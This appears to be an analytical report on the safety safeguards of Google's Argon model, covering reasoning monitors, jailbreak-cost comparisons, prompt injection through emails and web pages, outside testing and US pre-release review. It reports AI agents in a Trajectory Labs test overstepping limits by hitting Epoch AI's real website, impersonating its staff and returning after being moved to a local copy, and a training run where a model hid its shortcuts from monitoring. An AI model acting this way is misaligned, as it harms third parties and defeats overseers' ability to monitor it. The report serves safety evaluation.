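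The last real-time layer is a monitor that follows Argon's reasoning and can end the conversation partway through. It can catch a request that looked harmless until Argon began working on it. Argon normally reasons before it answers, so the monitor has a chance to act before the user sees anything. If it acts later, the user may already have read part of the answer. The monitor has less evidence when the reasoning doesn't reveal the aim, as happened with some of the shortcuts in Google's training run.

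At a later stage, Google can look for patterns across many conversations and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get dangerous help. Closing an account can't undo the harm from even one dangerous answer already given, and a banned customer may come back under another name. Charging for Argon probably helps a little, since each new account needs a way to pay.

For vetted defenders, who can use a version without the cyber filters, Google relies on its membership rules instead.

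### Coverage and robustness

In its safety report, Google measures the coverage and robustness of its safeguards. Coverage is the share of harmful use that the filters catch. Robustness is how well the filters resist people actively trying to get past them, and how severe a jailbreak is when one succeeds. Google evaluated coverage for cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, and robustness for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm.

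A model needs both coverage and robustness. High coverage is of little use if a modest effort gets around the filters. Robust biology safeguards are also of limited use if they omit a whole class of dangerous questions, because an attacker could ask those questions.

Severity matters because a simple count would treat very different jailbreaks as equal failures. One might work half the time and get a vague answer to a single question. A far more dangerous one might get detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject and work for anyone who copies it.

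The most reassuring result comes from biology, where Google most needed it. External testers tried to get past Argon's biological safeguards and have it help with sub-tasks, each of which is one piece of a larger harmful project. They succeeded on fewer than 1% of the sub-tasks.

The meaning of this result depends on which sub-tasks the testers unlocked and how hard they tried. A sub-task might ask for something in any university textbook, or it might be the step at which most attackers would fail. Unlocking fewer than 1% would be impressive after months of work by skilled testers, but the same figure after an afternoon would be weak evidence. The result also applies only to the safeguards as they were during the test, and Google may have tightened or relaxed them since.

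Even so, it is better evidence than Google's finding that Argon refuses more CBRN prompts than earlier models. That finding only compares Argon with Google's own past models, which did not perform very well.

### How earlier Gemini models held up

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cyber attacks. The researchers built a toolkit that automatically combined known techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts.

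Finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, and $58 for Grok 4.5. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000 for either model, at least 46 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit, not what one would sell for. They assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, FAR.AI found that real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The group also held some attacks back, so it doesn't treat a model that survived as certified secure. However, the figures may not fully reflect the risk that an attacker who sends thousands of suspicious prompts will lose the account.

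FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers were already running defenses against each class. Six months earlier, Google's probe paper had described probes in use in Gemini. Those probes may have covered only some products or some kinds of harm, but FAR.AI's result shows that a developer can have layered safeguards and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

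Android Authority had earlier relayed a report that Aim Intelligence, a South Korean startup, got past Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards in five minutes and obtained instructions for making dangerous weapons. One skilled team's quick success is weaker evidence than FAR.AI's comparison, which applied the same attacks to every model.

Google doesn't appear to have answered the July result directly. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* listed jailbreaks among the model's known limitations. The company wrote that it was "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance" and had recently strengthened its safeguards against severe risks. Google has responded to FAR.AI's findings before. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI credited Google with fixing problems in Gemini 2.5 Pro after FAR.AI disclosed its results on whether models would try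 to persuade people of harmful things.

Argon came out eight months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google says it has stronger safeguards, so the $300 figure may be badly out of date for Argon. The external biology result also suggests an improvement. If testers unlocked fewer than 1% of sub-tasks, they fell far short of the three quarters that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. But the two tests used different questions and methods. Running FAR.AI's toolkit on Argon would show whether Google had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI promised to add new models to its leaderboard, but by early December it did not appear to have published such a test of Argon.

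### Prompt injection

Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone else. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize a user's recent emails. If one of the emails contains hidden instructions, the agent might follow them and, for example, forward private information to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need a Google account, so account enforcement is of little help.

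According to Punto Informatico, Google reports that Argon followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of its tests.

A 0.7% success rate is low for one attempt, but attackers can make many. If someone hid instructions on a page that a million agents visited, and the rate held, 7,000 agents would follow them. Most pages contain no such instructions, so an ordinary user's risk on an ordinary day is much lower than 0.7%.

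An average can also hide a few very effective attacks. If Google tried 1,000 different hidden instructions, Argon might follow each of them 0.7% of the time, or it might always follow seven of them and never follow the rest. The average would be 0.7% in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who found one of the seven could use it successfully every time. The success rate of the best attack would therefore be more useful than the average to a company deciding whether to let Argon read its customers' emails.

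The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read and summarize might produce a misleading summary, while one in the Gemini app's tasks mode could have access to a user's shopping and booking accounts.

### Who tested Argon from outside

Outside groups tested Argon's abilities in CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, and external red teams tested its safeguards. None appears to have published its own account, so readers have to rely on Google's summary of the findings.

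The access outside testers get matters as much as who they are. Testers who can turn off the safety filters can measure what the model is able to do, and those using the ordinary product can measure how well the filters work. In 2024, Google gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off. A reassuring result for Argon would be much stronger evidence if testers had the same terms than if they had only a few days with a chat window.

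Google has a lot of discretion over such tests. According to Google DeepMind's page on frontier safety, Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate" under its Frontier Safety Framework. Google also selects the testers and reports their results, which makes the testing less independent than an audit, though it doesn't mean that Google distorts the results.

The best-documented outside test is by Trajectory Labs, which published its own report. It gave about 40 Argon agents the impossible task of getting the official answers to benchmark questions that didn't exist. The agents ran with the API's safeguards on, according to IT之家, and began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark.

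After Epoch AI noticed the activity, it set up a way for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests to an interface the researchers had prepared and sent 487 messages, some of them posing as Epoch AI employees. The next morning, Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI what was happening, and the two agreed to continue on a local copy of the site, but some agents got back onto the real one.

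Misuse filters are poorly suited to this problem. Nobody had asked for an attack, so input screening had nothing obvious to flag in the original request, and the harm came from what the agents did over many steps. Google has a separate real-time monitor for agents that misbehave without being told to, but it is unclear whether it was running for Trajectory Labs. Account monitoring had the best chance of detecting this, since 36,411 requests in three hours is more than three a second.

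### The US government's pre-release review

Google also took part in a voluntary US process that gives officials access to models before release. Much of that process is secret.

US government testing of AI models began with agreements between companies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

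CAISI's tests cover cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Desmarais, 2026, Euronews). Officials can test versions with some safeguards reduced or removed, and had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026). Tests like these can check Google's conclusions about Argon's abilities, but not how well its safeguards work.

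In June, President Trump signed an order that set up a broader review. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) linked the order to alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), national security agencies would get 30 days to examine the most capable models, but no power to approve or block a release. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license.

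Google and other companies agreed to a detailed framework at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, including which models it covers and the thresholds it uses. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that they could not see rules that might later apply to them. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also found many details confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished in September.

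Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a published list of exactly what officials test could help a developer prepare a model for the tests or help an attacker find what isn't tested. That argument is weaker for basic facts, such as whether the government finished testing Argon before its release and whether it raised any objections. Neither Google nor the government appears to have published either.

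If officials had the full 30 days before the general release on 13 October, they must have received Argon by 13 September, more than two weeks before Google announced it. The 13 days of early access for defenders would have been too short alone. The Israeli news site Ynet noted that the announcement came two days after Trump gathered AI leaders to sign a joint safety agreement. Google's plans must have been well advanced by then, so the timing doesn't show that the agreement affected them.

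### Google's record of safety reporting

Google's reporting on Argon is much better than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year and a half earlier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Among other things, Google had agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models' risks. It would not tell Fortune whether the US or British government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

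Google's explanation was that the release was experimental. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, Google published a model card on 16 April that didn't mention outside testing, then added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers" on 28 April.

The card was six pages long, and Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its information on safety tests "meager". A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was generally available. This promise was consistent with the policy in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which provides for one detailed report per model family. But "experimental" and "preview" describe the developer's plans, and the public could use or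 misuse the model under either label.

By November 2025, Google was publishing its main safety results at about the same time as its models. It released Gemini 3 Pro that month, along with a separate report on the model under its Frontier Safety Framework. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the report still didn't name the outside testers. He argued that named testers should be able to confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

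Google DeepMind published Argon's model card on the day most customers got the model. The safety report is more than 90 pages long and covers problems that reflect poorly on Google, such as the training run in which a model learned to hide its shortcuts. The report is dated October, so Fairwind members probably had Argon before they could read it, but those members were vetted organizations.

A longer report also gives outsiders more to check, but so far they seem to have checked only parts of it. Cheng's post focused on the training run, and no independent group appears to have published a full review of the safeguards section by early December.
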